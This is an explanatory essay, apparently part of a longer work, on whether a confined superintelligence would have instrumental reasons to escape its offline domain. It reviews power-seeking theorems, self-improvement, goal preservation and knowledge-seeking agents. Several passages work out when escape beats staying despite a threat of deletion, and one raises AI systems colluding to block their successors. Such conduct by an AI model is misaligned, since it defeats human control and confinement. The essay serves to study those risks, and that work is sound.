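Gallow also points out that the downsides of pursuing something useful can outweigh the benefits. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires. His answer is less convincing when the downsides are effort and the risk of failure, because greater ability could reduce both whatever the AI wanted.

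In the toy case, a moderate risk of failure reverses the result, and most goals favour staying once the chance of success falls below about 79%. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a failed attempt to leave is worth 0, and the chance of success is p. Leaving is better when p times the best outside value is greater than the best inside value. The probability that both inside values are below x is x², and the square of the best of eight outside values averages 0.8, so leaving is better with probability 0.8p². That is 80% if success is certain, about 65% if the chance of success is 90%, and 20% if it is 50%.

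*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, accepts Gallow's criticism and concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". It argues that if an AI's goal takes time to achieve, switching the AI off too early leaves that goal less fully achieved, whatever other agents might want. This argument does not depend on counting goals. A similar argument about confinement would have to show that the AI could achieve its own goal more fully by leaving.

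### Why an AI's goal is not a random draw

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that Turner's theorem does not show that an agent will pursue power just because power would be useful to it. An agent acts on the goal it has. Most rearrangements of that goal would favour something else, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped those numbers, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the share of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign values to actions at random. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence with even an imperfect capacity to learn morality from its training.

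This is a strong objection to treating the toy case's 80% as the probability that a real AI would want to leave, but it does not show that the probability is low. Training might favour goals that leaving would serve, for example by rewarding an AI for getting as much done as possible, and the probability could then be higher than 80%. The theorem cannot settle this because it does not model training.

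Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. He imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, splitting each of the two inside outcomes in the toy case into 16 trivial variants gives 32 outcomes inside and 8 outside. Staying is then optimal 80% of the time, although nothing important has changed.

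Thorstad argues that if the trick would work on a real AI, developers have an easy way to keep it harmless. If a sophisticated AI would instead treat the variants as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. The second case seems more likely. But unlike extra ways to count sheep, extra hardware could affect how well the AI achieves its goal. The important question is whether the goal is sensitive to the differences between the outcomes.

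### Near-absolute power and the confined superintelligence

Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence thesis, using a more general model than Turner's. In this model, an agent has more power if its position lets it choose from a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and asks how an agent with a random utility function would choose between two positions.

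| The more powerful position offers | Would a random agent choose it? |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | More likely than not |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room for improvement in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A wider range by the first standard, after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| A wider range by the second standard, after relabelling outcomes | More likely than not |

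By these definitions, survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction, because an agent that survives could still choose to do nothing. Getting information without giving anything up also expands its options, since it can ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks that, with some idealisation, money, energy and computing power fit the strongest definition, because they could help with almost any aim. An AI that gained outside hardware while keeping everything in its domain would gain power by that definition, but trying to leave would not meet it if the AI could lose what it already has by failing.

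Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because ruling out the disaster gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 3/12 instead of 1/9. Predicting which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore requires knowing how common each type is.

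This difficulty largely disappears if one position offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, especially to an agent that would otherwise have very little influence. Power-seeking is much harder to predict in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope to come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things a person wants, such as a quiet life.

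A confined superintelligence might not meet all the conditions under which Tarsney's argument is strongest. If its goal concerns the wider world, confinement leaves it with very little influence over what it cares about, so staying is a poor option, and strict confinement makes it poorer. But getting out would not in itself give the AI near-absolute power, since others might still be able to oppose it. A single superintelligence with no serious rivals might meet the conditions, but one of several with similar abilities probably would not. In that case, Tarsney's argument would be much less useful for predicting what the AI would do.

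An AI with a domain-limited goal may already have nearly all the power it can use. A superintelligence that cares only about the arrangement of some files on its own machine can probably arrange them as it likes, and ruling the world would add little except protection against interference. One that wants to prove theorems has less control over its results, because it may run out of computing power while there are still theorems to prove. Near-absolute power over the world would then be useful to it, even though it doesn't care about the world itself.

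## Self-improvement as the objective

An AI that has to keep improving itself is even more likely to run short of computing power than one that proves theorems. Whether that gives it a reason to leave depends on whether self-improvement is a means to another goal, a task people have assigned, or its final goal.

Omohundro expected almost any AI to improve itself as a means to its other goals. Such an AI improves only in ways that serve those goals. Turchin (2018) gives the example of an AI that maximises paperclips in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. It would develop the abilities it needed to make more paperclips, but not the ability to write verse. It would leave its domain to improve itself only if it expected the improvement to lead to more paperclips.

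Developers cannot rule out this kind of self-improvement just by not asking for it. Turchin suggests that an AI with an unrelated task might decide to improve itself because it is too weak to do the task well, wants complete certainty of success, thinks somebody may shut it down before it finishes, or has a task with no end.

If people have told the AI to improve itself, whether it has reason to leave depends on why it obeys. If it wants to do what its operators intend, and they intend it to stay on one machine, leaving would mean failing at the task. If training has taught it to want high scores, it has reason to leave whenever outside resources would raise its score and the score would still count.

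If an AI's final goal is self-improvement, no other goal determines how much improvement is enough. Turchin describes an "optimization trap", in which an AI expects so much from self-improvement that it never returns to its original problem. An AI that values improvement for its own sake has no original problem to return to. It has a reason to leave the offline domain if it expects to improve more outside.

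### What improvement draws on

An AI can improve by finding better algorithms, or by getting more computing power, more data or harder tests. An offline domain can supply some of these, up to a point.

| Source of improvement | What is available offline | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | New programs and better ways of reasoning, if the AI can change its own code or rules | The best program that fits on the machine, or the best one the AI can find |
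| More computing power | Only what the AI frees by making its software more efficient | The capacity of the hardware |
| More data | The library, and data the AI generates itself | Facts that the library neither contains nor implies |
| Harder tests | Problems with checkable answers, and contests between versions of the AI | Questions that only events or experiments outside can settle |

Turchin guesses that more hardware could improve an AI by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and specialised chips by another 100 to 1,000. A confined AI could get neither, but Turchin thinks it might still improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 through learning and better rules for its own thinking. AlphaZero offers some support for this, since it surpassed the best human players after several hours of training against itself. But the rules of a game determine who has won, whereas a confined AI that wanted to get better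 at predicting the economy would have nothing to check its predictions against once it had used up its library.

More hardware also brings diminishing returns. According to Turchin, a chess program's search depth grows with the base-3 logarithm of the number of positions it examines. A program that examines 1,000 times as many positions therefore looks only about six moves further ahead, counting each player's turn as a move.

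Turchin replies that gains of different kinds multiply, and identifies about 30 kinds of improvement. If each one only doubled the AI's ability, the total gain would be 2³⁰, or more than a billion. If ten of the 30 were available offline, they would multiply the AI's ability by about 1,000, and an AI that got out could multiply it by about a million more with the other 20. Nobody has shown that the gains are independent in this way, so the figures only illustrate how modest gains could combine to give an AI a strong reason to leave.

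Testing may be the first thing to exhaust a fixed machine's computing capacity. Turchin gives the example of a new version of a chess program that is 1% better than the old one, so it wins about 5,050 games in 10,000 and loses 4,950. Ignoring draws, a program that was no better would do at least that well about 16% of the time. Reducing that chance to about 2% would take about 40,000 games, and an improvement half as large would need four times as many. As an AI runs out of large improvements, it has to spend a growing share of its machine's time checking whether the small ones are real.

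Developers face a similar limit. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress in AI and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If the same is true of a confined AI, solving its software problems would make outside hardware more attractive to it.

### Two versions of the instruction

Whether a self-improving AI would accept confinement depends heavily on how the developer words the target. "Raise the score on this fixed test using this machine" limits both the task and the hardware, while "become as capable as possible" limits neither.

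A machine with a finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them gets the highest score possible on that machine. Once the AI has found such a program, a second computer cannot raise the score. But finding one may be very hard. A memory of just 300 bits can hold more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the AI could not try them all. Outside computers might help it find a better program, which it could then run on the original machine. The AI might also find the answers to the test outside.

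The developer therefore has to define "using this machine" to cover the search for a better program as well as the final run, and to exclude outside information. An AI that really had this goal would gain nothing by using outside hardware, because a score it reached that way would not count. It might still have reason to protect the machine or to make certain of its score, but these problems arise with any goal that has a stopping point.

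The goal "become as capable as possible" isn't limited to a particular machine, so all hardware counts. The word "capable" is also a problem. Turchin uses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If capability means the same thing, money, allies and control of territory might add to it as much as better reasoning does. Capability in this sense is close to power as Turner and colleagues define it.

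An AI with self-improvement as its objective would come close to having power as its final goal. Escaping would itself be an improvement, because an AI that can act on the world can achieve more goals than the same AI in confinement. A developer could remove this direct reason to leave by making the best possible reasoning the objective instead. But the AI could still reason better with more hardware, so it would have reason to leave if the gain were large enough to justify the risk.

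### Why an AI might decline to improve

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. A more capable successor might have different goals and would be better at pursuing them. The AI would face the same danger from its successor that people face from a superintelligence.

An AI might try to avoid this by training its successor with the same rewards that shaped its own goals. Salib replies that identical rewards can produce different goals because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns an unintended goal that leads to the same behavior in training as the intended one. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept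 collecting all the keys, including those it didn't need.

Salib imagines an AI that receives rewards for making paperclips and learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster for the original AI because it will use up metal that the original wanted to bend.

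Whether an AI would foresee this depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a successor with other goals, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works out what would happen for each order in which these abilities could emerge.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognising risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align its successor |
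| Recognising risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves itself, stops when it sees the risk, and resumes once it can align its successor |
| Improvement, alignment, recognising risk | Improves itself without stopping |
| Alignment, recognising risk, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can |
| Alignment, improvement, recognising risk | Improves itself as soon as it can |

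Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because the abilities would emerge from easiest to hardest. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs to be very good at AI research. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

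This prediction is only partly reassuring about confinement. Salib accepts that an AI could run faster on better hardware without retraining, and that this would be relatively low-risk because its goals would probably stay the same. An offline domain cannot supply that hardware. So an AI that feared changing its goals would have more reason to want improvements it could make only outside than those it could make inside. However, Salib points out that upgrading its own hardware could require many real-world actions that people might notice, perhaps even building a semiconductor factory. Running much faster might also change the AI's priorities.

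Salib also suggests that AI systems might act together to stop people from building more capable ones, which would threaten the existing systems and make them obsolete. An AI with that motive would have a reason to affect the world outside its domain even if it did not want to improve itself.

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial amount of AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives figures from a November report by OpenAI. In October, the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without human intervention. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79%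 of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

People still set the tasks. In the September report, OpenAI writes that people choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

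Salib observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. Much more advanced systems now help build their successors on request, although nobody has solved alignment. This suggests that an AI can state the argument without acting on it. It does not refute Salib, who expected that people might push ahead regardless and whose prediction concerns AI systems that act on goals of their own.

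### Gans's model

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. In Gans's imaginary economy, people differ in power, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. Let f(s) be the resources of a person with power s, and c(y) the cost to an AI of reaching power y. The AI ends up with

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

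The AI keeps gaining power as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the extra resources needed to overpower them. If this is true for every person, the AI takes everything. This is Gans's version of the story in which an AI turns the whole world into paperclips.

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Under these assumptions, a paperclip AI would never switch on the power specialist. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all the resources to gain more power, so there would be no paperclips. The paperclip AI would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because it could keep control of their resources.

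Salib identifies two strong assumptions in Gans's argument, that the AI relies on power specialists and that it cannot solve the alignment problem. Gans does consider a specialist whose goal is to hand over whatever it acquires. It might still keep some resources, because it could never be certain that its work was finished and might be unable to switch itself back on if it were needed. But Gans accepts that the result fails for a single, integrated AI that can improve itself and remain committed to its original goals, and he does not settle whether such an AI is possible.

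Even if both assumptions hold, Gans's AI seeks more resources than it starts with, but it gets them through voluntary trade instead of seizing them. A confined AI in the same position would still want resources from outside.

### When improvement is the final goal

Salib's AI declines to improve itself because it would lose something else it values, such as bent metal. Suppose instead that an AI's only final goal is for a more capable AI to exist. A more capable successor satisfies that goal even if it cares about something entirely different.

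If the AI wants to become more capable itself, a separate successor would be a rival. Salib expects AI systems to have self-regarding goals like this, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. Such an AI might refuse to build a successor but would welcome more hardware, which again gives it a reason to leave confinement.

An AI might also want improvement to continue indefinitely. It would then have that one goal to protect, because a successor that cared only about casting metal might stop improving once it could cast metal well enough. However, if instrumental convergence holds, successors with many different goals would keep improving because it would help them achieve those goals, so the AI would have less reason to fear a change of goals than Salib's metal-bender does.

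A change could also break the AI. Turchin points out that a risk-neutral AI should avoid improving itself if its chance of success without improvement is greater than its chance afterwards multiplied by its chance of surviving the process. With a 60% chance of success now, a 90% chance after improvement and a 50% chance of surviving, it should not try to improve, because its overall chance would fall to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. This is a reason for caution even if improvement is the final goal, because an AI that breaks itself fails at that goal. But being cautious means testing changes carefully, which takes computing power.

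Gans shows only that an AI which does not specialise in gaining power would refuse to switch on one that does. If "capable" includes power, an AI that wants to be as capable as possible already resembles the one that specialises in gaining power, so the result does not apply to it.

These arguments for declining improvement are therefore weakest for an AI that values improvement for its own sake, which is also the AI with the most direct reason to leave. They would be somewhat stronger if its training had misgeneralised. An AI trained to improve itself might instead have learned to value a particular kind of test or way of solving problems, and it could then have reason to avoid creating a successor that did not share that preference.

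### Slight preferences about the outside world

Self-improvement could also give an AI a reason to leave, even if it had almost none before. An AI that redesigns itself chooses what its later versions will want. Even a slight preference about the outside world gives it some reason to choose a design that shares the preference or holds it more strongly, because that design would do more to satisfy it. An AI that is indifferent to the outside world has no comparable reason to stay indifferent. Accidental changes could introduce such preferences, and later versions would then protect them.

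Turchin describes how such an accident might happen. An AI probably would not change its final goal on purpose, but after a major redesign it might have to encode the goal in a new way and could make a mistake in doing so. It would then have no reason to correct the mistake, because the altered goal would now be its own.

An AI that gives slight weight to what happens outside its domain could still reject a new design for itself that gives it more. Let D be the value of what the AI achieves in its domain and W the value of what happens outside, and suppose the AI maximises D + 0.01W. If two designs would both achieve 100 in the domain, but one would also achieve 10 outside, the AI prefers that one by 100.1 to 100. Suppose a third design gives D and W equal weight, and would give up 10 units of D to gain 50 of W. The AI would count this as a loss of 10 and a gain of only 0.5, and would reject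 the design.

So an AI that compares designs carefully would not let a slight preference overrule its main goal. The worry is more serious when the main goal doesn't favor any option, either because several designs serve it equally well or because the AI has already achieved it completely. A superintelligence with a small enough domain might often be in that position. Its narrow goal would give it no reason to leave, but also nothing to outweigh a slight preference for leaving. An open-ended goal of self-improvement would nearly always give the AI something to weigh against that preference, but the goal itself would be a much stronger reason to leave.

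Restraint is more likely than indifference to persist through self-improvement, because an AI that places some value on staying within its limits, or on leaving the outside world alone, has a reason to choose designs that share that value.

### Do agents have reason to keep their goals?

Salib's argument and the worry about slight preferences both rely on Omohundro's claim that an AI would try to keep the goals it has. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that giving up a goal does not count as failing to take a necessary means to any goal the agent has.

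Suppose an AI that wants to win at chess gives up this goal at noon. It plays as well as it can until noon and badly afterwards, but by then it no longer wants to win, so it isn't failing to do what any of its goals requires. The obvious objection is that the AI decided to give up the goal while it still wanted to win, and could foresee that it would win fewer games as a result.

The disagreement depends partly on what it means for an action to serve a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. Keeping a goal normally promotes it in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether an agent that drops the goal is irrational.

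In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader objected that the dispute was only about words. The reader argued that the AI systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a drug that made him willing to kill, whatever philosophers said about the rationality of taking it.

This is a good reply if the AI judges every action, including changing its own goals, by its current goals. Agents that maximise expected utility with a fixed utility function do this by definition. But an AI could be less attached to its goals, just as a person might not mind losing interest in a hobby. Southan and colleagues give a reason to think that such an AI need not be irrational, so intelligence alone would not guarantee that it protected its goals. Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires has only a weak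 bias towards preserving them supports the same conclusion.

If they are right, Salib's argument applies less strongly to an AI that modifies itself than to one that builds a separate successor. An AI that builds a successor still cares about bent metal and has a rival for it, whereas one that modifies itself may stop caring about bent metal.

This would be a problem for developers who rely on a domain-limited goal. An AI that protected its goals would protect that one through every round of improvement, but an AI that didn't might start with no interest in the outside world and develop one as it improved, without making a mistake by its own standards.

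## Discovery as the objective

An AI whose objective is to improve itself would want outside hardware because the hardware would make it more capable. An AI whose objective is to make discoveries might want the same hardware, but it might also want facts about the outside world, because some discoveries are about that world. Its reason to leave therefore depends on the kind of discovery it has to make.

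### Three kinds of discovery

Discovery includes proving statements from fixed axioms, explaining a fixed set of data, and learning about the world by experiment. Only experiments require contact with anything outside the domain.

In mathematics, what an AI can prove depends only on the axioms and the rules of logic. A mathematician in a sealed room can reach the same theorems as one with a laboratory, given enough time and paper. More computing power would still help, because the AI could search more widely. No general method can calculate, from a provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. So there will always be theorems that a machine of fixed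 size can't prove, including some that take only a line to state.

If an AI has to explain a fixed set of data, such as a library of star positions, everything it has to explain is also inside its domain. One way to compare explanations is to write each as a computer program that reproduces the data and see which program is shortest. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, so an AI that has found a short one usually can't be sure that no shorter one exists, and it could use more computing power to keep looking.

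But computing power cannot replace missing data. John Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the example of two hypotheses, one that emeralds are green and another that they are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Records made before Tuesday fit both equally well. The AI may have good reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis, but it can rule out the other only by learning the color of an emerald after Tuesday.

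Experiments supply data that the library lacks. The AI might not have to leave to get this data, because people could run the experiments it proposed and add the results to its library. But it would then depend on those people for which experiments were run and how quickly. If they ran one a week and the AI could run a thousand a day in its own laboratory, it would still get far more data by leaving. The task of finding out what is true of the world therefore gives an AI a use for access to the outside world, unless its developers can find a way to judge science without checking it against real effects.

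### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter have worked out what an ideal agent would do if its only goal were to learn. They started from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could describe and acts to maximise its rewards. Somebody has to supply those rewards, so in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced them with knowledge to remove the need for a teacher. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), all three defined a version for environments that involve chance. Such an agent acts to learn, unlike a proposed design called Scientist AI, which would explain observations without acting to obtain more.

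The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν). Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, measured in bits:

Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν).

The entropy is 0 if the agent is certain of one hypothesis, and it is higher if several hypotheses have similar probabilities. After an observation e, the agent updates its probabilities, and its information gain is the fall in entropy:

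IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e).

The agent does not know beforehand what it will observe, so it averages over the possible observations, weighting each by the probability ξ(e) that it currently gives it:

E[IG] = Σ ξ(e) [Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)].

The agent chooses its actions to maximize the total information it expects to gain over time. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that the expected information gain also measures how far the predictions of the individual hypotheses differ from the agent's overall prediction. An experiment is therefore most valuable when the hypotheses predict different outcomes.

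Suppose an AI thinks that a sealed box contains either a magnet or a piece of wood, with a probability of 1/2 for each. The entropy of its belief is 1 bit. Holding a reliable compass next to the box would reduce the entropy to 0, so the expected gain is 1 bit. A compass that gave the right answer only 90% of the time would leave the AI 90% sure, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain would be about 0.53 bits. Tossing a fair coin would have an expected gain of 0, because the result doesn't depend on what is in the box.

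An agent that wanted only to be surprised would value the coin toss. Aslanides describes two of Orseau's earlier designs for agents that seek observations they consider improbable. These agents explore well in environments without chance, but random noise can trap them, and they would watch television static forever. Such an agent might have little reason to leave an offline domain that contained a random-number generator. If its input carries 8 bits at each step, perfectly random input already gives it the highest possible average surprise, and nothing outside could raise it through the same channel. But its developers would get no discoveries from it. The agent that Orseau and colleagues defined does not count noise as information, so it would turn to something else once it had recognised the noise as noise.

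### When the domain runs out of information

Aslanides and colleagues tested several kinds of agent in small grids of tiles, where an agent could sense only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. Suppose an AI's domain is a grid with 100 unknown tiles, each with an independent 50% chance of being a wall. The AI can gain at most 100 bits of information. After mapping 99 tiles it can gain only 1 more bit, and after mapping all 100, nothing it does in the grid has any value to it.

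The outside remains as valuable to the AI in the meantime. Suppose the AI could learn 900 bits outside and still finish mapping the grid if it escaped, but its operators would delete it if it tried and failed. The inequality for staying or leaving then gives these results.

| Left to learn in the grid | Value of staying | Value of leaving successfully | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
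| 100 bits | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 bits | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 1 bit | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |
| Nothing | 0 | 900 | Any chance above zero |

So a threat of deletion deters this AI less and less as it learns, even if its chance of getting out never improves. Once it has mapped the whole grid, deletion would take away nothing it values. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. That would normally make it cautious about anything that might get it deleted, but an agent that values only learning is already trapped once it has nothing left to learn in its domain.

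Operators could restore the deterrent by supplying new data. If the AI expected another 100 bits to arrive, staying would again be worth 100 and the threshold would return to 10%. The deterrent would last only if operators kept supplying data and the AI believed they would continue.

Developers could instead restrict the AI's hypotheses. An agent's total information gain can never exceed the entropy it started with. If all of its hypotheses were about the walls of the grid, its goal would be complete at 100 bits, and a camera outside would add nothing to its information gain. The ideal agents in this research consider hypotheses about every environment that a computer could simulate. Their goal would normally never be complete, because there would always be hypotheses that they could not rule out, as with the emeralds.

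The theory covers learning from data and experiments, but not mathematics, because its ideal agents have unlimited computing power and immediately know everything that follows from their beliefs. They would gain no information from a proof, however difficult, and would have no use for a faster computer. A real AI could learn a great deal by computation alone, so it would take longer to run out of things to discover in its domain. Unlike the ideal agents, it would also have a reason to want outside hardware.

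### Why the agent would not feed itself false inputs

An AI that had run out of data might try to make up more. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers what different agents would do with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it.

An agent that maximises reward would program the box to constantly show the highest possible reward. An agent whose goal depends only on what it observes would program the box to show that the goal is met. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly would program the box to show a simple pattern and block input from the outside world, which it might fail to predict.

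Ring and Orseau argue informally, without a proof, that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box. The agent would already know what the box would show, because it had written the program. All the hypotheses under which the agent has such a box predict the same inputs, so using it could not rule any of them out. The agent would gain no information from the box, while observing the real environment might still help it distinguish between hypotheses.

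This is good for developers who want real discoveries, since the AI could not satisfy its goal by fabricating results. But it also removes one way an AI might be content with its domain. The other three agents could get everything they valued from a device on their own machine, though even they might not stay inside, because they would want to protect that arrangement. Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable assumptions, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box would behave just like an agent whose only task is to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent has a more direct reason to look outside, because once it has learned all it can from its library, it cannot gain more knowledge by writing new material itself.

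### The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

In the best-known story about a discovery objective, somebody asks a superintelligent AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI needs no outside data for this, but it realises that more computing power would improve its chances, so it turns the planet into computers and kills everyone in the process.

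Writers often attribute the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but its exact origin is uncertain. Longterm Wiki reproduces a recollection by Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalls Minsky saying in about 1990 that "converting the resources of the universe into computers" could be a subgoal of a machine with a different goal.

The AI in the story has no interest in power or in anything physical. Its task appears to have an end, because the hypothesis is either true or false. It takes over the planet because it does not know how much computation it will need, and because its goal gives no weight to the people who live there. Suppose it expects a 60% chance of success with its own machine and a 99% chance with the planet's resources. If it cares only about the answer, and a failed takeover would leave it no chance of success, it should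 attempt any takeover that is more than about 61% likely to work.

That comparison leaves out a better plan. A patient AI could try the problem on its own machine first and consider a takeover only if it got stuck. Whether it would get stuck depends on how hard the problem is, and there is now some evidence about the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The proof of November 2026

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI system. He announced the proof on 20 November 2026, along with a proof of the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions. He released it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof and the checks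 that followed.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the whole proof on the university's computers and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checking programs accepted it.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the work took about six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate a method that mathematicians had used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields. A draft of the proof in ordinary prose, which Alpöge chose not to publish, ran to more than 250,000 pages.

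*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), published in August, gives more detailed figures for an earlier and less successful attempt. An Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the staff member told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, additional AI agents working on parts of the task. Thirty of them looked for new ideas without success, and two developed the main ideas.

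Claude improved a result related to the hypothesis on that occasion, but did not prove the hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. It produced 31 million tokens, or fragments of words, over both sessions. The full proof must have taken many more, since the prose draft alone would contain 75 million words at 300 words a page.

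Settling the Riemann hypothesis did not take a planet's worth of computers or any experiments. Maier reports that volunteers rebuilt the proof on an offline system and got exactly the same result. A developer with a sufficiently capable AI, a mathematical library and enough hardware could presumably have had the AI do this task offline.

This does not refute the thought experiment. Claude was working with people, on computers they provided, and its developers had not built it to care only about the hypothesis. The AI in the story is a superintelligence with this one goal and nothing else to restrain it. The proof shows that such an AI might have had little to gain from the planet's resources in this case, but not that it would have known this in advance. In August, Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and an AI deciding whether to seek more computing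 power would have faced similar uncertainty.

An AI with this goal might also have had some use for more computers after finding the proof. Volunteers ran the proof through one checking program after another, and each successful check made an undetected error less likely. The volunteers could stop when they were satisfied, but an AI that cared only about having settled the hypothesis would always have a slight reason to run another check. However, as in Carlsmith's example of the AI that keeps checking its paperclip, such a small gain in certainty would not justify much risk. The story is more plausible with an open-ended task, such as proving as many theorems as possible.

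Claude's work in August also involved outside contact, because it had its subagents download 54 papers to check that nobody had already found its result. Although a theorem's truth depends only on the axioms, its novelty depends on what other people have proved, and an offline library can settle that only up to the date it was compiled. Developers who want a confined AI to have no interest in the outside could ask it only for proofs and check for themselves which ones are new.

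They would need similar care if they wanted proofs that people could understand. Maier wrote two days after the announcement that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. Rubinstein used AI systems to help write a guide to it, but the guide's 265-page second version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. If the AI's objective included making people understand a proof, its success would depend on people's minds, which are outside its domain.

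### The argument from curiosity

Some people hope that an AI interested in the outside world would be safe for the people who live there. In 2023, Elon Musk proposed that his new company, xAI, build a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He expected it to be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

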